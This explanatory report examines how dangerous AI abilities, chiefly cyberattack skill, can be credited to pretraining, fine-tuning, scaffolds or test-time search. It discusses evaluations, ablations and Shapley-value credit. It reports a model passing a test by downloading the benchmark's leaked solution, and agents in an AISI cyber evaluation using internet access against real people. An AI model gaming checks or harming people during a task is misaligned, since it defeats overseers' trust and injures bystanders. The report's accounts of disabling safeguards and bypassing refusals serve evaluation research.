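# Attributing dangerous AI capabilities to the base model, fine-tuning or test-time search

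## How an AI system gets its abilities, and which ones count as dangerous

Capability attribution is the attempt to work out which part of an AI system gives it a particular ability. The systems discussed here combine a large language model, which learns from text to produce text, with software that lets the model run commands, search the web and keep working on long tasks. Developers train the model in several stages, then run it with tools and a set amount of computation, and any of these steps can determine whether the system succeeds at a task. Attribution matters for dangerous tasks because companies and lawmakers must choose which part to test, restrict or guard.

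In late 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran models against Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models received an objective and no further guidance. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the count at 12 runs out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

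All three models faced the same network, so the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that something in the newer models made the difference, but it doesn't show which stage of training was responsible. GPT-6.2 Astra also had a computer with network access and a very large allowance of tokens, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that would normally get in the way. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. Zorz reports that, according to AISI, better software around the model, a bigger budget or human steering could improve the results further. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between the performance they measured and the performance they could get with this extra help.

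### From raw text to a working model

OpenAI does not release the intermediate versions of its models, so the Astra models are poor subjects for following the training process. K2-Horizon, a family of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a better subject. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) published checkpoints (saved copies of the models) from every stage of training, along with data and code.

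A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it learned to predict the next token across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. This stage used most of the computation, and the team credits it with most of the model's knowledge and general command of language. The result is the base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or carry out a job.

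Mid-training continued next-token prediction on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected material: long documents, code, worked reasoning, instruction following, and records of AI agents doing tasks. The amount of text the model could process at once grew from 8,000 tokens to 512,000, which matters a good deal for an agent whose task depends on steps it took hours earlier.

Fine-tuning is the further training that follows, and it has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning and then use RL, but the K2 Team mostly reversed this order. It trained five separate specialist models by RL, in areas such as search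 and tool use, merged their weights into one model, and finished with supervised fine-tuning aimed at the remaining weaknesses.

Because the team kept its checkpoints, it could test each one on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer terminal.

| Checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model | Tasks passed | Badly formatted responses per attempt | Attempts with a loop of repeated interruptions |
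|---|---|---|---|
| After mid-training | 37.8% | 1.49 | 12.9% |
| After RL and merging | 46.1% | 3.26 | 11.6% |
| Released model, after supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% | 0.11 | below 1% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the Terminal-Bench pass rate by 24 points and RL raised it by eight, but fine-tuning may not have added three times as much ability. RL included no tasks related to Terminal-Bench, so its eight points came from skills learned on other tasks. The supervised examples included recordings made with the same software that connected the model to the terminal in the test. From these the model learned to write commands in the format the software accepts, and to wait when the terminal stalls instead of interrupting it repeatedly. Some of the 24-point rise therefore came from learning to work with the test's software. *K2-Horizon* does not separate that part from a general gain in competence,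 and a test with different software might have shown a smaller rise.

### What happens when the model runs

The only sharp division in this process is the end of training, after which the weights stay fixed. Pretraining, mid-training and both kinds of fine-tuning change the weights, while the software and computation at the time of use do not.

The software around a model is called a scaffold, or harness. It passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, stores notes, and repeats the cycle until the task ends or the budget runs out. Some differences between scaffolds matter even though they seem minor. Terminus-2, the scaffold used in the K2-Horizon test, gives the model a continuous terminal session in which a command can hang. Others run each command separately, which avoids this problem.

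Test-time search is the extra computation that a system performs while in use. The model may reason for longer, make repeated attempts, or explore several approaches and keep the best. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use a token budget: serially, on one long attempt in which the model builds on its mistakes, or in parallel, on many shorter, independent attempts. In the main experiment, the researchers ran six models through one simple scaffold with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. The model could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. When the record of an attempt grew too long, a summary replaced the older part. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity tasks for which the researchers had data from earlier work. A score therefore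 depends on the test protocol as well as the model, and a fair comparison of two models uses the same protocol for both.

Tools can supply information that a model never learned, even when its weights don't change. The K2 Team found a fairly clear case when it audited its own results. In one run, the model accidentally destroyed the data it was supposed to recover. It passed only because it used internet access, which is part of the scaffold, to find the benchmark's published solution and download what it needed. The audit flagged 24 of the released model's 500 passes as exploiting leaked answers or similar shortcuts. Counting those as failures lowers its pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. The team reported no such audit for the earlier checkpoints.

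### Where the stages run together

The names of the stages suggest cleaner divisions than developers observe. Mid-training is the obvious trouble spot. *OctoThinker* (2025) places it between its neighbours in computation and data and remarks that no widely accepted definition exists. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a more formal version. Training is a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starts from the weights that the previous phase left behind. Mid-training is any phase in between, typically with a dataset smaller than the pretraining corpus and larger than the fine-tuning set:

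|D_pre| > |D_mid| > |D_target|

The ordering holds within K2-Horizon, whose final supervised fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, but it does not hold across developers. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes a mid-training stage of 280 billion tokens for one of the company's models, which is smaller than K2-Horizon's fine-tuning stage.

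The training stages also overlap in content. Mid-training has the same objective as pretraining, but much of its newer material, such as instructions and agent records, is also found in fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) proposes applying RL at this stage too. Pretraining no longer uses only raw text either. The K2-Horizon pretraining data include a set of instruction-following examples in the style of fine-tuning data. An evaluator who tests "the base model" may therefore be testing a model that has already been trained on instruction-following examples.

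The scaffold also enters training in much the same way. Records of agents at work made up 10% of NVIDIA's mid-training mixture, and the full collection of records came from more than ten scaffolds, including the commercial coding tools Codex and Claude Code. In an early comparison on a benchmark of real software repairs, Singhal and colleagues found that mid-training improved the final score by less than a point without the agent records and by 3.8 points with them. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V4 and Step 3.5 Flash were also trained on agent data during mid-training. So when an evaluator swaps one scaffold for another, part of the change in score reflects which scaffolds were used in the model's training.

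### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a system could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Companies and government institutes focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research. Automated research worries them because a system could help develop its successors faster than people can check them. The same skills also have good uses, such as finding software flaws so they can be repaired, so the evaluation measures what a system can do without predicting how people will use it.

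Cyber evaluations include capture-the-flag challenges, in which the system must exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These challenges test skills in isolation, but real attacks chain many skills together, so AISI also builds whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One earlier range, described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

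Biological evaluations have to be more indirect, since nobody can responsibly test the finished product. Evaluators ask models about laboratory problems or compare how well people perform with and without a model's help. Zero Energy measured only autonomous success, which is separate from how much a model helps people.

Developers turn scores into decisions by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger protections. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for cybersecurity and a "Critical" one above it. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the company announced that it could not rule out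 the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) then confirmed that the model had reached it, explaining that Astra can do such things "with the right tools and access". The model's classification therefore rests on what it can do as part of a larger system.

To measure the limit of a model's ability, evaluators have to get past its refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments in which some altered models refused almost everything on harmful subjects, even requests to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers could not tell whether the ability had survived. Evaluators usually avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse.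 This matters more as models get better at refusing. When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra was the stronger model, but it could have looked weaker to someone who tested only the public versions.

Giving agents realistic tools during an evaluation can put real people at risk. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming. But an evaluator who withholds tools for safety may well measure less capability than an attacker could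 get.

### Who controls which part

Attribution matters to policy because different people control different components. A rule on a developer's training run does little to limit an ability that comes mainly from a scaffold someone else wrote.

| Component | While the developer keeps the weights private | Once others have the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | The developer alone decides | Too costly for most to repeat, but anyone with enough hardware can continue from where it stopped |
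| Fine-tuning | The developer, plus customers if it sells them the service | Anyone with the hardware and suitable data |
| Refusals and monitoring | The developer | Monitoring falls away, and further training can weaken refusals |
| Scaffold | The developer, a company building on the model, or a user | Anyone |
| Test-time search | Whoever pays, within the developer's limits | Anyone, within the limits of their hardware |

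The later stages in the table seem to be growing more important. The second International AI Safety Report, an expert review quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), found that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including extra computation at the time of use. The computation for the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, which many individuals could afford, but ordinary customers could not buy the model with its safeguards off.

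A developer that serves a model from its own computers keeps considerable control over how it is used. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. Theft of the weights would remove that control. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints among the model's protections. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can partly bypass such defences because it doesn't require access to the weights.

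Some developers publish their models' weights. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said it would publish the weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an attack on a cyber range once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed American models, tested without their safeguards, completed it six or seven times. The gap is real, but a developer cannot recall published weights, and people will be able to run them with later scaffolds and larger budgets. K2-Horizon's public checkpoints also include versions from before the final fine-tuning, so a user who dislikes the effects of the last training stages can download an earlier version. The largest finished model takes up 758 gigabytes and needs a server with several specialised chips to run.

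## What it means to credit a capability to one component

To trace an ability to pretraining, fine-tuning or search, people first need a claim about the ability that is specific enough to test. "This model can find software flaws" is too vague because a tester still has to choose the programs, decide what counts as finding a flaw, write the instructions, pick the tools and set a budget. Two careful testers could make these choices differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same weights.

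### What "this model can do X" means

A claim that a model can do X needs a standard of reliability. If doing X under some conditions were enough, a program that picks tokens at random would count as a capable hacker, because it would write a working attack given an enormous number of attempts. The right standard depends on the purpose. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at a cyber range, which would be little use to a company that wanted a dependable security tester but would be enough for an attacker able to make ten attempts.

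Success can also be a coincidence. A model may have memorised the answer or, like K2-Horizon in the run described earlier, downloaded it. Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have often analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Similarly, a language model can do X if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X whenever that output is best explained as an attempt at X. This doesn't require the model to have intentions, because a tester can check for an attempt by changing the input. If a model reports a flaw in a program, the report should change when the tester repairs the flaw and stay the same when the tester only renames the variables. A model repeating a published description of the flaw may well still report it after the repair.

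Measuring how often a model succeeds when it attempts a task separates its ability from its willingness. Refusal training makes attempts at harmful tasks rarer, but the remaining attempts may succeed as often as before. Evaluators who use a helpful-only model are trying to measure this success rate.

The phrase "under some conditions" leaves the resources unstated. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes them explicit by defining capability as the probability of success within a computation budget. If that probability is below a tiny cut-off, ε, the task is effectively impossible for the model. If it is above a higher cut-off, δ, the model solves the task reliably. In between, results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. A larger budget can move a task between these categories without any change in the weights. For example, a system that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts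 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100, although someone or something must then recognise the attempt that worked.

A complete claim about ability is therefore something like "with these weights, this scaffold, these tools, this token budget and this number of attempts, the system succeeds at task X at least a fraction δ of the time." Some evaluators would add a fine-tuning budget, though strictly speaking the fine-tuned model is a different model.

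The line between a model and its resources is partly a matter of convention. It makes sense to count whatever stays fixed in every test as part of the model. A company that offers a model only through its own scaffold and filters can reasonably make claims about all three together, but a company that publishes the weights has less reason to, because other people can change everything around the weights.

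### Three questions in one

Someone who asks where an ability comes from may want to know which stage of training gave the weights what the task requires (history), how far performance would fall if a particular component were missing (dependence), or which component would be hardest for someone else to obtain (scarcity). The answer to each question can be a different component.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components: planning instructions, a tool interface, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how closely each answer matched the correct one. Combinations with the tool interface averaged 0.204, and those without it averaged 0.043.

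The tool interface therefore matters most by the test of dependence. But the interface changed no weights, so the model's skill at reading a question and using what a tool returns must have come from its training. The interface is also easier to obtain, since a competent programmer can write one, while very few organisations could pretrain the model.

In the Zero Energy tests, the three answers are all different. The newer models' advantage probably arose in training, the attack depended on network access, which is easy to get, and the hardest thing for an outsider to get would have been a model with its safeguards off.

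### Dividing the credit

Experiments can answer the dependence question most directly, but even that question has more than one numerical answer. Suppose a hypothetical system has three components: a strong base model in place of a weak reference one (P), fine-tuning for the task (F), and test-time search (S). Evaluators run every combination and record how often each succeeds.

| Components present | Success rate |
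|---|---|
| None (the weak reference model alone) | 0% |
| P | 10% |
| F | 0% |
| S | 0% |
| P and F | 30% |
| P and S | 30% |
| F and S | 5% |
| P, F and S | 60% |

Write N for the full set of components and v(A) for the success rate when only the components in a set A are present.

Remove-one credit starts from the full system and takes out component i:

v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing P lowers success from 60% to 5%, so P gets 55 points of credit. Removing only F or only S lowers it to 30%, so each gets 30 points. The credits add up to 115 points, although the system gained only 60.

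Add-first credit starts from nothing and adds component i by itself:

v({i}) − v(∅)

On this measure P earns 10 points while F and S earn none, which leaves 50 of the 60 points without an owner.

The Shapley value avoids both problems. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to share the winnings of a group of cooperating players. It adds the components one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each component with its average contribution on arrival. For n components, the formula is:

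credit(i) = Σ [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A that does not contain i, |A| is the number of components in A, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in A arrive before i. Three components have six possible orders. P adds 10 points in the two orders where it arrives first, 30 in the two where it arrives second, and 55 in the two where it arrives last:

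(10 + 10 + 30 + 30 + 55 + 55) / 6 ≈ 31.7

The same calculation gives F and S about 14.2 points each, and the three credits add up to 60.

| Component | Remove-one | Add-first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, strong base model | 55 | 10 | 31.7 |
| F, fine-tuning | 30 | 0 | 14.2 |
| S, search | 30 | 0 | 14.2 |
| Sum | 115 | 10 | 60 |

The methods disagree because the components interact. P alone achieves 10% and F alone achieves 0%, but together they reach 30%, so 20 points appear only when both are present. P and S also have a joint gain of 20 points, F and S have a joint gain of 5, and another 5 points appear only when all three are present. Remove-one credit assigns each joint gain in full to every component involved, so it counts the same points two or three times. Add-first credit leaves out joint gains. The Shapley value divides each joint gain equally among the components involved.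 Without joint gains, all three methods would give the same figures.

Shapley's method has a strong mathematical defence because it is the only method that satisfies four plausible conditions at once: the credits add up to the total, components that contribute identically get equal credit, a component that never changes anything gets none, and credits from two separate tasks can be added together. But these are conditions of fairness, and nothing in the experiment shows that P and F each actually produced ten of their 20 joint points.

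The method also requires many test runs, because the number of combinations doubles with each new component. It is practical for scaffolds, which evaluators can switch on and off. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applied it to the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of AI agents. Liu calculated exact values for the five components on HotpotQA: 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning, which means planning made the system worse on average.

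Liu reports that tool use captured 70% of the total value, counting negative credits as if they were positive. With their signs kept, the five credits sum to 0.164, so tool use contributed more than the whole net gain and the other components together reduced it. Both descriptions are correct, and a percentage of credit is hard to interpret without knowing which total it uses. Few developers could afford a similar study of pretraining, because it would need a separate base model for every choice under test. Most experiments on training therefore change one component at a time.

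### The choice of reference model

Removing a component means putting something else in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes this point about methods that measure how much a model relies on each part of its input. Some replace the removed part with zeros, some use typical values, and others train a new model without it. Some image methods blur the part being removed, but this fails for something as large and smooth as a mountain.

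Base models raise the same problem, since a system with no model can't run. Evaluators need a substitute, which might be a set of untrained weights, a smaller model, last year's model, or a model pretrained without certain data. Suppose the evaluators in the invented example choose last year's model, which is nearly as good as the new one. The four results with P stay the same, but the success rates without P are now 8% for the older model alone, 20% with F, 20% with S and 45% with both.

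| Component | Shapley value, weak reference | Shapley value, last year's model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| P, strong base model | 31.7 | 9.0 |
| F, fine-tuning | 14.2 | 21.5 |
| S, search | 14.2 | 21.5 |
| Total gain | 60 | 52 |

The base model's share has dropped from more than half of the credit to about a sixth, although the finished system is the same. All the add-first credits change too, to 2 for P and 12 each for F and S, and P's remove-one credit falls from 55 to 15. Only the remove-one credits for F and S stay at 30, because those comparisons keep the strong base model in place.

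Either model is a legitimate reference. Comparing against the weak model estimates how much the system's ability depends on having a strong base model. Comparing against last year's model estimates what the newest pretraining run added, which is probably more useful to someone deciding whether a new release needs new protections. A statement like "most of the ability comes from pretraining" has no definite meaning unless the speaker names the reference.

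The base model can determine whether another component helps or hurts. In Liu's experiment, adding reflection to tool use lowered the score of the eight-billion-weight Llama model from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised the score of a 70-billion-weight version from 0.369 to 0.441. The smaller model's score also fell over ten repeated runs, averaging 0.233 without reflection and 0.193 with it. The larger model's gain comes from a single run of 100 questions, so the reversal is suggestive and its size is uncertain.

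### Measuring gains in pretraining compute

Points of success are also hard to compare across tasks. Ten points on a mathematics test may represent more progress, or less, than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by converting improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

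1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a search method, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which a model without the improvement would reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In tests of AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, a version with 300 million weights and a million attempts per problem outscored one with nine billion weights and a thousand attempts. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so the thousandfold increase in attempts had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100.

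Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results on techniques that developers add after pretraining. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5 and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, although some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
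|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on some benchmarks, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Verification: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
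| LATS: an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT: fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tasks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and they are rough even for those. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, so many of the numbers are lower bounds based on whichever models the original papers compared. Those papers may also have used benchmarks on which their techniques did unusually well. One estimate for a combination of fine-tuning and majority voting was 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of the estimates from that method implausibly high. Any single row is less credible than the broad pattern, which is that additions that took little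 compute could produce improvements that would otherwise have required many times more pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same idea to the first models trained by RL to reason at length before answering. It estimated that the improvement was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with individual estimates mostly between 1 and 100. Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the extra thinking by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer model's extended thinking off and then on. The two contributions were roughly equal, which for a tenfold gain would mean about threefold each.

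That split assumes that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI considers plausible but could not confirm. It also depends on how long the newer model is allowed to think, because larger token budgets tended to give larger gains. The order matters too, because the comparison adds training first and thinking second. A long thinking budget might have helped the older model much less, and then adding thinking first would give thinking a smaller share and training a larger one. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, would require testing the older model with a long thinking budget, which was not done.

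Converting credit into compute does not solve the problem that techniques interact. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several techniques would yield less than the product of their separate gains, but lacked the data to check. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern among improvements to pretraining. When they tested changes on small models, one at a time and then together, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9.

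The gain from a technique can also vary with scale. A language model's prediction error typically falls towards a floor as compute C grows, and the part above the floor follows a power law. Suppose that part is b × C^(−β) for an old method and a × C^(−α) for a new one. Setting the two errors equal shows how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one:

gain = (b / a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β − 1)

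If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is larger, the new method improves faster with compute, so the gain keeps growing as developers use more compute, even without further inventions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalisation, a standard adjustment inside the network, as an example of an improvement that helped consistently at different model sizes.

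Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency gain from replacing the older LSTM network design with the transformer, which underlies modern language models, grew with compute. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on which design is used as the reference. They considered a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts, a feature that runs only part of the network for each token. The series improves in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. The experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, so the 63% is an extrapolation, but the dependence on the reference follows from the mathematics.

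*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that better algorithms have mostly helped large training runs, so past progress does not fit the usual model, capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In that model, the two contributions add on a logarithmic scale, so each has a clear share of the credit. The paper suggests that the algorithms may have mostly helped large runs because developers were planning large runs and designed for them. If so, growth in compute influenced which algorithms people invented, and part of the credit for A belongs to T.

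Some gains have no equivalent in pretraining compute. A model without a network connection can't break into a network, however long its pretraining, so the scaffold that supplies the connection has no C′ and its compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues left out estimates for many agent scaffolds for this reason. The measure also fails when extra pretraining barely raises the score on a benchmark, because even a small improvement then looks equivalent to an enormous training run. Epoch AI points out that there may not be enough data for a training run many orders of magnitude larger than today's, so such a run may not be possible.

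### When every component is necessary

A more radical objection is that dividing credit among cooperating causes makes no sense. Biologists know a version of it from arguments about genes and environment. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Richard Lewontin's criticism of attempts to attribute group differences in IQ scores to genes. He argued that any division of variation into genetic and environmental parts depends on which genotypes and environments the sampled population contains. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* attributes to Lewontin and colleagues the stronger view that nobody can truly partition variation among its causes in genetics and development.

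Dependence on a sampled population is much like dependence on a reference model. The stronger view also has force for AI systems. Suppose P, F and S achieve 60% together and every smaller combination achieves nothing. Remove-one credit gives each component all 60 points, add-first credit gives each zero, and the Shapley value gives each 20. The 20 comes entirely from the rule that joint gains are split equally. It would be the same if one component had cost a billion dollars and another had taken an afternoon, so it does not measure which component mattered more. The objection is therefore right about shares of credit when the components are strictly necessary to each other.

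Most decisions don't require shares, though. A company considering a cap on search needs to know how the cap would change the success rate with everything else unchanged. In the original example, removing search lowers the rate from 60% to 30%. That effect would be definite and measurable even if all the components were necessary. Similarly, a developer deciding whether to filter its pretraining data or a government deciding whether to restrict a fine-tuning service needs to know the marginal effect of the component it can change.

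Some purposes require dividing credit, such as sharing liability for harm among a model developer, a scaffold developer and a user. The Shapley value might be a reasonable convention for this, but choosing it would be a decision about fairness, and the parties could also reasonably dispute the reference point.

A component's marginal effect depends on which other components are present and how capable they are, so marginal effects can't simply be added together. In the original example, removing F or S alone loses 30 points, but removing both loses 50, because only P's 10% remains. Fine-tuning adds nothing to the weak model by itself, so a regulator who measured it there would have concluded that it was harmless. But it adds 20 points to the strong base model, and 30 when search is also present.

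The effect of leaving out a component also depends on how people respond, and so on how scarce the component is. If the developer leaves F out of a model whose weights are public, the success rate drops to 30% only until someone else repeats the fine-tuning. If repeating it costs a few hundred dollars, the lasting effect of leaving F out may be close to zero, regardless of how much credit F received in the calculations.

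## Experiments that change one component at a time

To measure a component's marginal effect, an evaluator first chooses the tasks, the scoring rule and the token budget. The evaluator then runs the system, replaces one component with its reference, runs the same tasks again and subtracts the second score from the first. Each task usually needs several attempts because a model can pass it once and fail it the next time. Most published experiments use one of four designs.

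| Design | What changes | What stays fixed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint comparison | The saved copy of one model's weights | Scaffold, tools, budget | What a stage of training added, given that scaffold |
| Common scaffold | The model | Scaffold, tools, budget | Which model does better in that scaffold, but not which part of its training is responsible |
| Full grid | Models, scaffolds and sometimes budgets, in every combination | Tasks and scoring | Whether the effect of one component depends on another |
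| Split system | The model in one role | The models and software in every other role | What one skill contributes |

### An early example with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study that compared checkpoints of GPT-4 and tested a series of scaffolds. METR had access to the base model and two released versions, from March and June 2023. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably had a different base model, because a difference in score could have come from pretraining.

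The 195 tasks came from 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers to repair, two very easy hacking challenges and hard questions that the agent could research online. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and scores had levelled off by that point.

| System | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
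| GPT-4 of June 2023, most elaborate scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

METR estimated that OpenAI's fine-tuning added 26 percentage points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own scaffold improvements added eight points, which was not statistically significant. It tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once a developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent.

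The eight points can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the last row of the table adds tools, test-time search and some fine-tuning all at once. The most elaborate version had more tools and better prompts, but it also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a second model, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings.

The 26-point difference is also less certain than it looks. METR spent only a day or two looking for a prompt that would get the base model to behave like an agent, and it thought more work would narrow the gap. It also kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve part of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents of about that strength. METR added fine-tuning first and the elaborate scaffold second, and never ran the base model in that scaffold, so it counted any gain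 that required both as part of the scaffold's effect.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

Testing every combination of components avoids the problem of order but takes many more runs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web use, science and customer service, with more than one scaffold on several benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. On a benchmark of tasks on real websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with another called SeeAct. An evaluator who tried only one of these scaffolds would have attributed part of its effect to the model. Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark also beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons on two benchmarks.

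METR found much smaller differences when it returned to the question. It normally tests models in two of its own scaffolds. In ReAct, a simple loop, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model drafts several possible actions at each step and rates them before taking one. Sceptics suspected that commercial coding tools would do much better, so METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two tools with METR's scaffolds. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR recalculated the result many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

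METR also checked whether the commercial tools had run out of tokens. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon. But in preliminary measurements described in a footnote, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so METR's two general scaffolds may not suit all models equally.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of model and scaffold combinations. It tested five models with each of three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were ReAct, a version in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, and a version with separate planner, actor and rater roles. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. But on the harder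 questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, 28 points, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of six.

The 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a software fault, which mostly affected Claude models in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. On the easier questions, excluding the crashes instead shrinks the gap for Opus, from 13 points to three. Neither method is clearly right, because counting crashes lowers a scaffold's score for a bug it didn't cause, while excluding them may remove the longer and harder attempts. Contrary to the plan, ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool. ReAct was the worst scaffold for Opus on the harder questions, so some of the 28-point gap may come from the difference in tools.

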